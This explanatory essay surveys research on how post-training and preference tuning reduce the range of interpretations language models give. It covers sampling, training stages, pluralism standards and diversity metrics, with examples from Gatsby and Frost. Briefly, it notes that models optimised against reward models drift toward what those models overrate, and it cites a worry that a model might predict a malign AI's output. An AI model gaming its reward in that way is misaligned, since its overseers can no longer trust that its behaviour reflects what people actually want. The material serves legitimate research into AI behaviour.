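# How Preference Tuning Narrows the Readings Language Models Give, and What Could Preserve Them

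## What a reading is, and how a model is trained after pretraining

A reading is one defensible interpretation of a text, one judgment of a moral dilemma, or one answer to an open question. Many texts, dilemmas and questions have several readings. People put such questions to large language models, the programs behind assistants like ChatGPT and Claude. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras found in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) that training a raw model to be an assistant tends to make its answers more alike. More uniform answers don't necessarily give fewer readings, because answers can also become more alike by losing errors or differences in wording.

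In F. Scott Fitzgerald's novel *The Great Gatsby* (1925), Gatsby looks across the water at night to a green light at the end of a dock belonging to Daisy Buchanan, the woman he loves. A class of thirty students would probably produce the readings in the SparkNotes study guide *What does the green light mean*: Gatsby's love for Daisy, money, and the American Dream. The literary scholar Bryant Mangum, in *The Great Gatsby, by F. Scott Fitzgerald, 1925*, also connects the light with money, but adds a go-ahead sign, springtime, and the "green breast of the new world" that Dutch sailors once saw.

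A student's answer has to be at least reasonable to count as a reading. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people from all backgrounds would agree with it. It calls an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant swaths of the population would agree with it. Testing for evidence and testing for agreement can give different results, since a popular interpretation may have no support in the text, but all of the readings above pass both tests.

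*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) reports that a Khan Academy tutoring chatbot, asked about the green light in *The Great Gatsby*, replied that it "represents my yearning for the past and my hope to reunite with ...". The chatbot stated this one reading as settled, though the "my" suggests that it was playing Gatsby, which would explain why it didn't mention other readings. Finding out how many readings the underlying model would give requires asking it the same question more than once.

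Gur-Arieh and colleagues also distinguish two ways a term can be open. A term is ambiguous when it has several discrete meanings. For example, "harmful" can mean physically, emotionally or reputationally harmful. A term is vague when it has one meaning with unclear borders. "Tall" has one meaning, but nobody can name the exact height at which it starts to apply, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* gives a man of 180 centimetres as a borderline case. Many terms are both ambiguous and vague. Even people who agree that "harmful" means emotionally harmful may still disagree about whether a sarcastic school report qualifies.

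The difference between ambiguity and vagueness affects what a researcher can count. For an ambiguous term, a researcher can list the meanings and see which ones a model gives. A vague term has no such list, so the researcher has to look at particular cases and check whether the model's verdicts divide on the borderline ones where people's do. Linguists use "ambiguity" more narrowly still. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) reserves the word for expressions with more than one meaning, such as "bat", and excludes phrases that merely leave something out. For example, "one of my sisters" does not specify which sister, but its meaning is clear. By that standard, Fitzgerald's words "green light" are not ambiguous, though what the light symbolizes is open to interpretation.

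### Answers as samples

A language model generates its answer to the question about the green light piece by piece, rather than retrieving a stored one. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end. This process defines a probability distribution over all possible answers, and the answer a user sees is a single sample from it. A reading's share of that distribution is the combined probability of all the answers that express it. Researchers estimate these shares by drawing many answers and sorting them by reading.

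Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. Suppose that after "The green light stands for" a model gives "love" 60%, "money" 30% and "hope" 10%. At temperature 1, the program draws with those odds. They become roughly 78%, 20% and 2% at temperature 0.5, and roughly 47%, 33% and 19% at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the program always takes "love". Many studies add top-p sampling, which keeps only as many of the most likely tokens as it takes to reach a given total probability. With top-p at 0.9 and temperature at 1, "hope" would never be drawn.

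A higher temperature evens out the probabilities of all candidate words, which makes senseless words more likely as well as sensible alternatives. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) likewise remark in *Artificial Hivemind* that higher temperatures tend to produce incoherent text. They drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1.0, while Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 at 0.6. The lower temperature itself reduces diversity, though Karouzos and colleagues used it for every model they compared. Because diversity scores depend on the sampling settings as well as the model, scores from different studies are rarely directly comparable.

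Samples can also differ in every sentence and still express one reading. A student who writes that the light is Daisy, always out of reach, and a student who writes that Gatsby stares at the dock and sees the woman he lost have said much the same thing. Karouzos and colleagues found this pattern in story writing. Between a base model and the finished reasoning model built from it, a score for varied word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while a score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Judged by distinct phrases alone, the stories became more diverse with training. The meaning score compares numerical representations of whole texts, but it doesn't count readings either. On a third measure, which checks whether one text contradicts another, the finished model's stories still differed in what they asserted.

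### The stages of training

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a standard account of how developers make an assistant. In the first stage, pretraining, they train a network to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?"

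Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers continue the same next-token training on example conversations that pair a request with a good answer, but they score the model only on the answer. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose approach later models followed, used about 10,000 examples, most of them by human writers. Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million, mostly text from other models such as GPT-4o. This training pushes the model, token by token, toward the specific answer in each example. If the answer in the green light example is "Daisy", training raises the probability of that answer and doesn't directly support any other reading.

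Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses comparisons instead. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers use many such judgments to train a reward model, usually a modified copy of the fine-tuned model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number for the answer's quality. The language model then writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and each update to the language model makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely.

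The reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and a language model optimized hard enough against it will drift toward whatever it overrates. To limit this, developers add a KL penalty, a term in the training objective that penalizes the model for moving away from its starting distribution. The larger the term's weight, β, the closer the model stays to that distribution and the less it can change to increase reward. Sorensen and colleagues object that this whole approach aims at an average preference and treats disagreement among people as noise. When annotators split eighteen to twelve over two readings of the green light, their disagreement is information about the readings, and averaging discards much of it.

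Direct preference optimisation (DPO), published in 2023, uses the same kind of paired judgments without a separate reward model. It trains the language model directly to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Lambert describes it as solving the same optimisation problem as RLHF with fewer components. Under either method, a language model can take the place of the human judge. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which people write a set of principles and a language model supplies the feedback.

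Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name that dates from the Tülu 3 work in 2024, replaces the reward model with a check on whether the answer is right. The check might compare a number with the known solution or run code against its tests. This suits mathematics and programming but not interpretation, because no program can check what the green light means.

Preference tuning is the part of post-training that uses judgments of which of two answers is better. It includes RLHF and DPO, whether people or models do the judging, but not supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Real training runs don't always keep these methods separate. The last stage of training for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, mixed checkable rewards with preference-based reward models. By 2026 several developers were training specialist models and then distilling them into one,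 which means training a final model to match the specialists on text that the final model generates. Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

If such a model gives only one reading of the green light, an outsider cannot tell from its answers which stage is responsible. Karouzos and colleagues therefore worked with Olmo 3, an open family whose developers released a copy of the model after every stage. Two of its branches go through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, but on different data. In a third branch, RL-Zero, the developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

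### Where variety can exist

Suppose all thirty students in the class now ask the same model the same question about the green light. They get thirty samples, which may spread over many readings or cluster on one. Interpretive diversity here means how many distinct readings appear and how evenly the answers are spread among them. When the answers concentrate on one or a few types even though others would be equally valid, researchers call this mode collapse.

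Sorensen and colleagues proposed a stricter standard for repeated samples, distributional pluralism, under which a model should express views in the same proportions as a given population. In an example from Ziems and colleagues, if 70% of the population holds an opinion, the model should express it 70% of the time. A model that spread its answers evenly over five readings would fail this standard if people heavily favored one of them. Applying the standard also requires choosing a population, and Sorensen and colleagues concede that it is unclear whose views a general assistant should match. The standard also does little for a student who asks only once, because she gets one reading and can't tell from it what the others are.

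A reader who sees only one answer can still get several readings if that answer contains them. Sorensen and colleagues call a model Overton-pluralistic if its answer sets out all the reasonable views. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. The natural measure is coverage, the share of the reasonable readings that the answer contains. A persistent risk is false balance, where an answer misjudges which views are reasonable and gives weak ones the same weight as strong ones. An Overton-pluralistic model might also return nearly the same text every time, so a researcher who only compared repeated samples would find little diversity even if each answer contained every reasonable reading.

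The choice between these two places can change a result considerably. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected 750 answers from 15 models to the request "Write a metaphor about time" and noted what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. Most answers gave one metaphor, but 132 offered a menu of several, and five of the models produced most of the menus. Across all the answers, the variety was equivalent to 6.23 equally common comparisons, but among answers that gave a single metaphor it was equivalent to only 1.86. Much of the variety was therefore within individual answers.

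A third place where different readings can appear is in answers to requests for a particular perspective. A model with steerable pluralism writes about money and class when asked for a Marxist reading of the green light, and about Fitzgerald's life when asked for a biographical one. Sorensen and colleagues see two difficulties: somebody must decide which perspectives a user may ask for, and broad labels invite stereotypes of the people they describe. Another limit is that users must already know a perspective exists to request it. A highly steerable model can still give the same view whenever the user doesn't request a particular one. This is default collapse, and a study that tests only steerability will miss it.

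The three pluralisms all describe a single model or system. Variety can also exist across models, as it would if every student in the class consulted a different assistant. Jiang and colleagues distinguish repetition within one model from similarity between models, and they found a good deal of both. When asked for a short description of a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from companies in different countries, produced some identical phrases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 71% to 82%. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may therefore add less diversity than it seems to.

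Schaeffer and colleagues dispute how convergence was measured. Any two answers to one prompt share a topic and usually a format, so they score as similar even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of same-prompt pairs with different ideas passed the 0.8 mark that Jiang and colleagues treat as a sign of convergence. But Schaeffer and colleagues also found that same-prompt pairs in the original study passed that mark two to three times as often.

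## Deciding which questions should keep several readings

Developers narrow a model's answers partly on purpose. A base model given "17 × 24 =" may continue with any of several numbers. After post-training, it should reliably give 408. Losing variety is a fault only on questions that should get several answers, so a researcher has to identify those questions before measuring the loss.

A model should keep several readings of a question available when reasonable people disagree about the answer, the available evidence doesn't settle their disagreement, and the user hasn't already chosen a reading. A sum doesn't meet these conditions because arithmetic settles it. The shape of the Earth doesn't either, because the evidence settles it even though some people still argue about it.

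A question about what Robert Frost's poem "The Road Not Taken" means should keep several readings. Many readers take the poem as praise for going one's own way. Others take it as gentle mockery of a man who will one day make an arbitrary choice sound like destiny, since he admits that the two roads were about equally worn. The text supports both readings. But if a student asks for help arguing that the poem is ironic, she has already chosen her reading, and a survey of the alternatives would get in her way.

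Evidence can usually settle only part of a workplace dilemma. Suppose a manager tells an employee in confidence that the company will lay off her friend, a colleague who is about to buy a house. Should she warn him? Evidence can show whether her contract forbids it and whether the layoff is only a proposal, and a model should answer those questions the same way every time. But sensible people disagree about whether loyalty to her friend outweighs her promise to her manager.

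Equality is a contested political term, so people can disagree about whether a school's admissions policy respects it even when they agree on every fact about the policy. Someone who thinks equality means the same rules for everyone may say it does, while someone who thinks equality means making up for unequal starts may say it doesn't. More facts wouldn't settle the question, which stays open unless the user says which kind of equality she means.

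Whoever applies the test has to decide who counts as reasonable, and on political questions that decision can be as contested as the question itself.

### What should vary in each kind of task

Even in the arithmetic example, two answers can share a result and still differ usefully. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, argue that the task determines both whether sameness is good or bad and what kind of difference is worth having. They sort prompts into eight types and specify for each what would make two answers meaningfully different to a user.

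| Kind of task | Example from Jain and colleagues | What should differ between answers |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | Nothing |
| Several correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | The answer, provided it is correct |
| Random choice | Roll a make-believe six-sided die | The outcome |
| Problem with a checkable solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | The method, but not the result |
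| Open-ended problem or design | Design a comfortable room that uses little energy | The approach |
| Encyclopedia question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle | Creative elements such as theme and tone |
| Advice or opinion | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | The view |

Two solutions can differ only in method. To count the divisors of 196, one solver lists them all and finds nine. Another factorizes 196 as 2² × 7² and multiplies (2 + 1) by (2 + 1), which also gives nine.

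Jain and colleagues tested what happens when methods ignore these distinctions, using 344 prompts and five models and drawing five answers per prompt. Earlier methods ask a model for "different" or "diverse" answers. On questions with one correct answer, those methods produced about two distinct answers on average, so at least one was wrong. Jain and colleagues instead had the model classify the prompt first and then ask for the kind of difference that suits its type. With GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet, this kept a single answer where only one was correct and increased variety on open-ended tasks. The method depends on the classification, though. Commercial models classified about 85% of prompts correctly, and open-weight models only about half.

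The table covers more kinds of variety than differences in interpretation. A model's die rolls should vary, for example, but a model that always rolls a four hasn't lost an interpretation. The table has no row for the meaning of a poem, though Jain and colleagues say their list isn't exhaustive. A question about a poem's meaning resembles an encyclopedia question, because the text limits which readings a reader can defend, but it also resembles a request for an opinion.

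### What a single reading can cost

Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the fullest account of why narrowing matters for questions that pass the test. They use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases in which a model interprets a term with several legitimate meanings in only one way, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally settle its meaning. They sort nine possible harms into three levels.

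Harms to the process of interpreting fall on the person who would otherwise have done it. Museums have piloted chatbots that answer visitors' questions about artworks, and a visitor who is immediately told what a work means may never try to interpret it. Harms to the output affect what the user believes. When a hiring manager asks which applicant is most qualified, "qualified" could refer to productivity, leadership or getting on with a team. The model applies its own standard and names a person, and the manager may mistake this for an objective assessment. Harms to the wider ecosystem build up over many uses. If a model translates a deliberately ambiguous phrase into one with a single meaning and later editions copy it, readers in that language may never learn that the original was ambiguous.

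Most of these examples illustrate what could happen, without measuring whether it has. The best-supported harm is to learning. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite several studies in which students using language models made less effort and gave weaker reasons. They base their prediction that society as a whole will become less able to tolerate ambiguity on magazine articles and on analogies with satellite navigation and search engines.

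People also settle ambiguous terms all the time, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues offer three reasons to treat models differently. First, models are cheap and always available, so one tendency in a model affects an enormous number of questions. Second, people are perhaps more likely to treat a human answer as something to think about and a model's polished answer as final. Third, when an institution such as a court fixes a meaning, an identifiable person gives reasons that others can challenge on appeal. The first reason seems the strongest. The second is an empirical claim that Gur-Arieh and colleagues themselves hedge, and the third doesn't distinguish models from teachers or friends, who also interpret poems without an appeals procedure.

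Scale matters more if the surviving reading favors one group. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) argues that where people's values differ, a model with uniform outputs will inevitably lean toward one part of the range.

Giving different users different readings doesn't remove every harm on the list. If a model explains "equality" to one user as identical treatment and to another as equal opportunity, the two may argue without noticing that they mean different things. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also count this as a harm. This risk is a reason to prefer giving several readings in one answer, at least for terms that people need to share.

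### The case for narrowing

Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to choose one reading to be useful at all, but they argue that the choice needn't be hidden. A translator has to write down some word, and an image generator asked for a woman in a kitchen has to give her some age. An interface could let users switch between a best guess and a set of alternatives, or could label the attributes the model filled in.

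Fairness is a second reason. Two people who post the same sentence should get the same verdict from a moderator, and a student's grade shouldn't depend on which sample the program happened to draw. Supporters of using language models in legal interpretation also hope that models will be more consistent than judges. Gur-Arieh and colleagues respond that consistency doesn't prove that the chosen reading was the only defensible one. They think agreement among models may be worse than disagreement, because it makes a contested choice look like a fact.

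This reply doesn't help a moderator who still needs a verdict. A better answer is a procedure they describe, credited to Dave Wilner, in which a model judges each case against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts conflict, the system marks the case as borderline and passes it to the people who write the policy. One final decision can then apply to everyone, and the disagreement is still on record.

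Predictability also matters for safety. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treated a pretrained model as a predictor of text the world might produce. A prompt narrows the prediction by supplying the text written so far, and they counted fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, as another way to narrow it. One of their main worries was that the model might predict the output of a malign AI system, so they wanted developers to steer it toward predicting something desirable, such as humans. If they are right, some of the variety in a base model is dangerous and losing it is a benefit.

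However, this argument supports removing dangerous sources, and two critics who disagree about Frost are not dangerous. A developer could in principle exclude the malign AI and keep both critics. It is unclear whether training can separate the two kinds of narrowing, and Hubinger and colleagues were unsure how well their account fits models trained with RLHF.

Some researchers also think that making answers better makes them narrower. Jain and colleagues found a large trade-off between diversity and quality in GPT-4o's answers when they measured diversity by vocabulary and quality by a reward model's scores. The trade-off became negligible when they measured both in ways suited to each task, though it stayed more noticeable for open-weight models. Language models judged both diversity and quality in the task-specific measures, so the result depends partly on how good those judges are.

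### What developers ask of their models

In the October 27, 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) asks for something close to the three-condition test. On factual questions, the model should favor the position with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. It should call genocide and slavery wrong, and it shouldn't pretend there are two sides to whether tall people may play sports. If a user asks for an argument that cities should limit buildings to three stories, the model should write one.

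When a topic has several significant views, OpenAI wants its models to give the strongest arguments for each, with attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". This is a form of Overton pluralism, though OpenAI doesn't specify whether acceptance or evidence takes priority when they conflict. Literary interpretation has no separate rule and presumably falls under this one.

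In one of OpenAI's examples, a user insists that the model pick a side in a debate. In the approved reply, the model flips an imaginary coin that lands on "YES". A reader can't tell from that single reply whether the coin is fair. If the model answered "YES" to every user who asked, it would be presenting a fixed opinion as chance.

OpenAI treats ambiguous requests separately, and there the main consideration is the cost of guessing wrong:

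- Asked about colleges in Rochester, the model should assume the city in New York, answer, and mention that the user may have meant another Rochester.
- Asked for the roster of the Giants, it should find out which team the user means, unless it already knows that she follows San Francisco.
- Asked by a developer to translate code and output nothing else, it should make a sensible assumption and get on with it.

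These requests differ from the question about Frost because the user knows which Rochester she meant. Once she says which one, only one interpretation is left. A clarifying question can't settle the meaning of a poem this way, since a student who asks what it means may have no reading in mind yet.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a later update to the Spec, on August 18, 2026, that covers teenagers, false premises and the model's account of its own limits, along with a few unspecified small changes. None of the named changes concerns contested questions.

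*Claude's Constitution* is the equivalent document for Anthropic's general-access Claude models. Anthropic calls it "the final authority on our vision for Claude" and says Claude uses it to construct synthetic training data. The wording of such documents also has to be interpreted. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that general principles rely on words like "harmful" and "biased", and that a model applying them has to pick a meaning. When the model's own output becomes training data, that meaning can carry over into later behavior without anyone having decided on it.

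Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and in a March 2026 post OpenAI called the Spec partly a target for its models. *SpecEval*, a 2025 study, tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 published statements about behavior, using each developer's own models as judges, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. That figure covers behavior in general, so models could be doing better or worse on contested questions.

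## Measuring the spread of readings

To find out how many readings a model gives of a poem or a dilemma, a researcher chooses prompts, fixes the sampling settings, and draws K answers to each prompt. The researcher then sorts the answers into readings, computes statistics from the counts, and compares the results with those from a base model or from people.

The prompts need to be ones on which reasonable people disagree, and a pilot can check whether they do. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) piloted 30 political questions with 100 Americans. They kept 15, dropping questions on which nearly everyone agreed, most people were neutral, or few people cared about the answer.

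The sampling settings should be the same for every model in the comparison, but a researcher also has to choose how to ask for the answers. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) describes an experiment that collected stories from post-trained models in three ways: with a plain request, with a request to brainstorm ideas first, and with a request for several varied stories in one conversation. In all three cases, the stories were less diverse than those of base models. If the experiment had used only the plain request, a critic could have objected that the models were never asked for variety.

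Base models pose another difficulty because they don't reliably follow instructions. In the same experiment, the researchers supplied the opening words "Once upon a time" and let the base model continue. A base model may also drift off topic or produce nonsense, which would count as variety if nobody removed it. A fair comparison discards both models' answers that aren't readings and reports how many were discarded.

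### Sorting answers into readings

The most direct way to sort answers is to have people read them. Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSPECTRA*, tested how well people and models recognize distinct opinions. They took 762 opinions on 100 topics from Kialo, a website where users argue for and against claims, and had GPT-4o rewrite each five times in the style of a Reddit comment. They then joined several rewrites into a passage and asked how many different opinions it contained. Human raters gave the exact number only 44% of the time and were off by about one on average.

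Human raters did much better when they chose from a list. Given one rewrite and all the Kialo opinions on its topic, they picked the right opinion 91% of the time. The two tasks differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that human coders should work from a written list of readings, with a category for answers that fit none of them.

Language models can do the same sorting far more cheaply. Of the twelve models that Nie and colleagues tested, the best at counting gave the exact number 36% of the time, and the best at matching picked the right opinion 85% of the time. Two models had a slightly lower average counting error than the human raters. All twelve are from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

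The models usually miscounted by splitting one opinion into several. On the 47 passages that every model got wrong, 71.5% of the answers were too high and 24.6% too low. One passage contained eight rewrites of four opinions, and half of the rewrites made the same point, that schools harm students' mental health by enforcing conformity. Models typically gave a count much higher than four, probably because they mistook differences in wording for differences in opinion. Some errors in the matching task, though, reflect how finely Kialo divides opinions. It lists "Trophy hunting helps conservation efforts" separately from "Trophy hunting benefits local communities", and a rewrite that mentioned both benefits could reasonably go under either.

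A model used as a judge can also be too lenient. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to decide whether an answer contained a given opinion. The model agreed with human raters 80% of the time in a check on 100 pairs, and most of its errors came from matching opinions that were related but subtly different. Both kinds of error can make the model being evaluated look more pluralistic than it is, since splitting opinions inflates the number of readings and lenient matching inflates coverage. Mundada and colleagues argue that leniency affects all models and so doesn't distort comparisons between them, but that seems too optimistic, because a long, vague answer gives a lenient judge more to match than a short, precise one.

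Answers that mention several views are especially hard to sort. Nie and colleagues also asked models which side a mixed passage favored overall, and 34 passages were misjudged by every model. Twenty of these conceded a point to one side before arguing for the other, as critics often do. An answer that begins "Many readers take Frost's poem as praise for independence" may go on to reject that reading, and a careless judge would still count the answer as supporting it.

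An entailment classifier is a smaller model that labels whether one text implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. It can group two answers as one reading when each implies the other. But contradiction is an unreliable sign that two readings differ. The green light in *The Great Gatsby* can stand for both love and money, so those readings differ without contradicting each other. Two stories with the same plot contradict each other if the hero is a baker in one and a sailor in the other, which may be why the stories that Karouzos and colleagues studied still differed by this measure.

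Embeddings take even less work to use, because they don't require a list of readings. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, placing texts with similar content close together, and a program can then group nearby texts. But as Schaeffer and colleagues objected, texts can also be close because they share a topic and format. Two opposed interpretations of a poem mention the same title and images and use much of the same vocabulary, so they may end up closer together than two versions of one interpretation that quote different lines.

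Researchers also have to decide how close two ideas must be to count as a match. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, collected unusual uses for everyday objects from people and from five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They counted a person's idea as reached if some model's idea lay within a certain distance of it. The models reached fewer ideas than a second group of people did at all three distances tested, but the proportion varied widely with the distance, at about 20%, 40% or 60% as many.

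Hand-sorting some of the answers will show how often any method goes wrong. Researchers can also check a method with control sets. In *Spoiler Alert* (2026), two language models rated the variety in sets of 100 predicted endings to a story. They also rated sets of duplicates and sets of endings to different stories, which showed the lowest and highest plausible ratings.

### From counts to a number

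Suppose a researcher samples twenty answers about Frost's "The Road Not Taken" from a base model. Ten take the poem as praise for going one's own way, six as gentle mockery, and four as regret for the road the speaker gave up. After preference tuning, eighteen of twenty answers take it as praise, two as mockery, and none as regret.

Counting the readings gives three before and two after. That misses much of the change, since a split of 18/1/1 would still count as three. Entropy also takes account of how evenly the answers are spread. If pᵢ is the share of answers that give reading i, then

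H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

and the effective number of readings is exp(H). For shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is 1.03 and the effective number is 2.80. After tuning, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 and the effective number is 1.38. The model has gone from nearly three equally common readings to little more than one.

*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) traces this way of counting to ecology, where it gives the effective number of species in a population. Unlike raw entropy, it gives meaningful ratios, because doubling the number of equally common readings always doubles the score.

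Small samples make the estimated effective number too low, because they often miss rare readings. Suppose the base model gives three readings, with true shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. If the researcher draws only five answers, the sample will miss at least one reading about half the time, and the estimate will average 2.27 instead of 2.80. With twenty answers, it will average about 2.7. Estimates for two models are therefore comparable only if the researcher draws the same number of answers from each.

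The absence of a reading from a sample is also weak evidence that the model no longer produces it. If the regret reading still had a 20% share after tuning, the chance of it not appearing in a sample of twenty would be about 1%, so its share has almost certainly fallen. But a reading with a true share of 14% would still be missing from about 5% of samples that size.

The number of answers needed to measure spread depends on the task. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) compared book reviews by models with reviews from Goodreads. They added reviews in batches of ten and checked how much each batch resembled the earlier ones. New reviews stopped adding much variety after about 100, which is several times more than many studies of readings collect per question.

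### Measures that skip the sorting

Many researchers compute a diversity score directly from embeddings. The most common is the mean pairwise distance, which averages the distance d over all pairs of answers:

D = 2 / (K(K − 1)) × Σ d(xᵢ, xⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

The distance between two answers is usually one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, a measure of how closely the embeddings point in the same direction. Once there are many readings, adding more barely raises the average distance between pairs of answers. If answers with different readings are at distance 1 and answers with the same reading are at distance 0, ten equally common readings give an average of about 0.90 in a large sample, and twenty give about 0.95.

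Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 such measures. They built collections of 10,000 items that differed only in the number of groups, in how evenly the items were spread across the groups, or in how far apart the groups were. A good measure should rise with each of these. Several measures beat mean pairwise distance on all three, and Graph Entropy, which first links the items into a network, did best overall. But the real texts in this test came from different Wikipedia topics. Two readings of one poem are much harder to tell apart than two topics, so the ranking may not hold for interpretations.

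Friedman and Dieng's own measure, the Vendi score, is an effective number that also allows for partial similarity. It starts from a table S that gives the similarity of every pair of answers, with 1 for identical answers and 0 for completely different ones. If λᵢ are the eigenvalues of S/K, the score is

V = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

When the answers fall into separate groups, with similarity 1 inside each group and 0 between groups, the nonzero eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the answers, and the Vendi score equals the effective number of readings. Two answers with a similarity of 0.5 score about 1.75. Friedman and Dieng advise using the score alongside a measure of quality, since twenty unrelated pieces of nonsense would score close to 20.

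Scores like this can seem more exact than they are. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) studied 73 websites that people had built with AI and reports a value of 12.0 for a version of the Vendi score, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.1 to 15.0. Sorting the same websites into groups gave an effective number of 8.0 or 6.0, depending on how much weight the formula gave to rare groups. Intervals are usually estimated by redrawing the sample many times with replacement, but that works poorly here because it duplicates items and so lowers the diversity.

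### Comparing a model with people

An effective number doesn't reveal which readings are common. A model that reversed the base model's shares, with 20% praise, 30% mockery and 50% regret, would also score 2.80. Distributional pluralism requires the model's shares to match a population's, and a standard measure of the mismatch is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With P for the people's shares, Q for the model's and M for the average of the two,

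JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

The divergence is 0 when two sets of readings have identical shares and 1 when they have no reading in common. If a class of students splits 50/30/20 among three readings of Frost's poem, a model that splits 20/30/50 among the same readings has a divergence of 0.10 from the class.

Coverage ignores the shares. If R is the set of reasonable readings and A is the set of readings that the answers contain,

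coverage = |A ∩ R| / |R|

Majer and colleagues measured both coverage and divergence. For each book, they grouped the sentences of 1,000 human reviews by topic, then sorted model reviews and further human reviews into the same groups. Some models covered nearly all the groups but gave the rarer ones too small a share of their writing, so they did fairly well on coverage and worse on divergence.

A model could get perfect coverage by producing every conceivable answer, including absurd ones, so Yang and colleagues also measure the share of a model's answers that resemble something a person wrote. In one illustration, people suggest using a rope to lasso cattle, to lasso cows, to make a swing, or as a belt. A model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing, and using the rope as a lash. Its answers cover three of the four human ideas, since lassoing cattle matches two of them, and two of its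 three answers are close to something a person said. The lash may be a good idea that none of those four people had, so this second measure depends heavily on having enough people.

On the everyday-objects task, a second group of people covered 89% of the first group's ideas, so 89% is a fairer target for a model than 100%. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 increased the models' average coverage from 21% to 50%, but lowered the share of their answers that resembled a human one from 97% to 92%.

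The table gives the main measures for the Frost example, assuming that any two answers give either the same reading or completely different ones, and that the class splits 50/30/20.

| Measure | Before tuning (10/6/4) | After tuning (18/2/0) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.03 | 0.33 |
| Effective number of readings | 2.80 | 1.38 |
| Vendi score | 2.80 | 1.38 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.65 | 0.19 |
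| Divergence from the class | 0 | 0.18 |
| Coverage of the three readings | 100% | 67% |

### OvertonBench

All of these statistics compare many answers. OvertonBench is the most thorough test so far of a single answer that sets out several views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues built it with 1,208 participants representative of the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Its 60 questions are the 15 political ones kept after the pilot and 45 about values and everyday life, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age.

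For each of three questions, each participant wrote a short statement of their own view and rated from 1 to 5 how well each of eight models' answers represented it. This produced 28,992 ratings. Participants also voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

An algorithm adapted from Polis, a system for public consultation, sorted participants into opinion groups by how similarly they had voted. The number of groups wasn't fixed in advance, and on the political questions it ranged from 3 to 19. Participants approved of 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from other groups, so the groups reflect real differences of opinion but overlap a good deal.

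A model's answer covers a group if the group's members give it an average rating of at least 4. The model's score is the share of groups it covers, averaged over the questions. The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 out of a maximum of 1.0. DeepSeek V3 scored highest and Gemma 3-27B lowest, and only Gemma's score differed significantly from the average. If a group counts as covered when any of the eight models covers it, the score rises to 0.687, which still leaves nearly a third of the groups uncovered on average.

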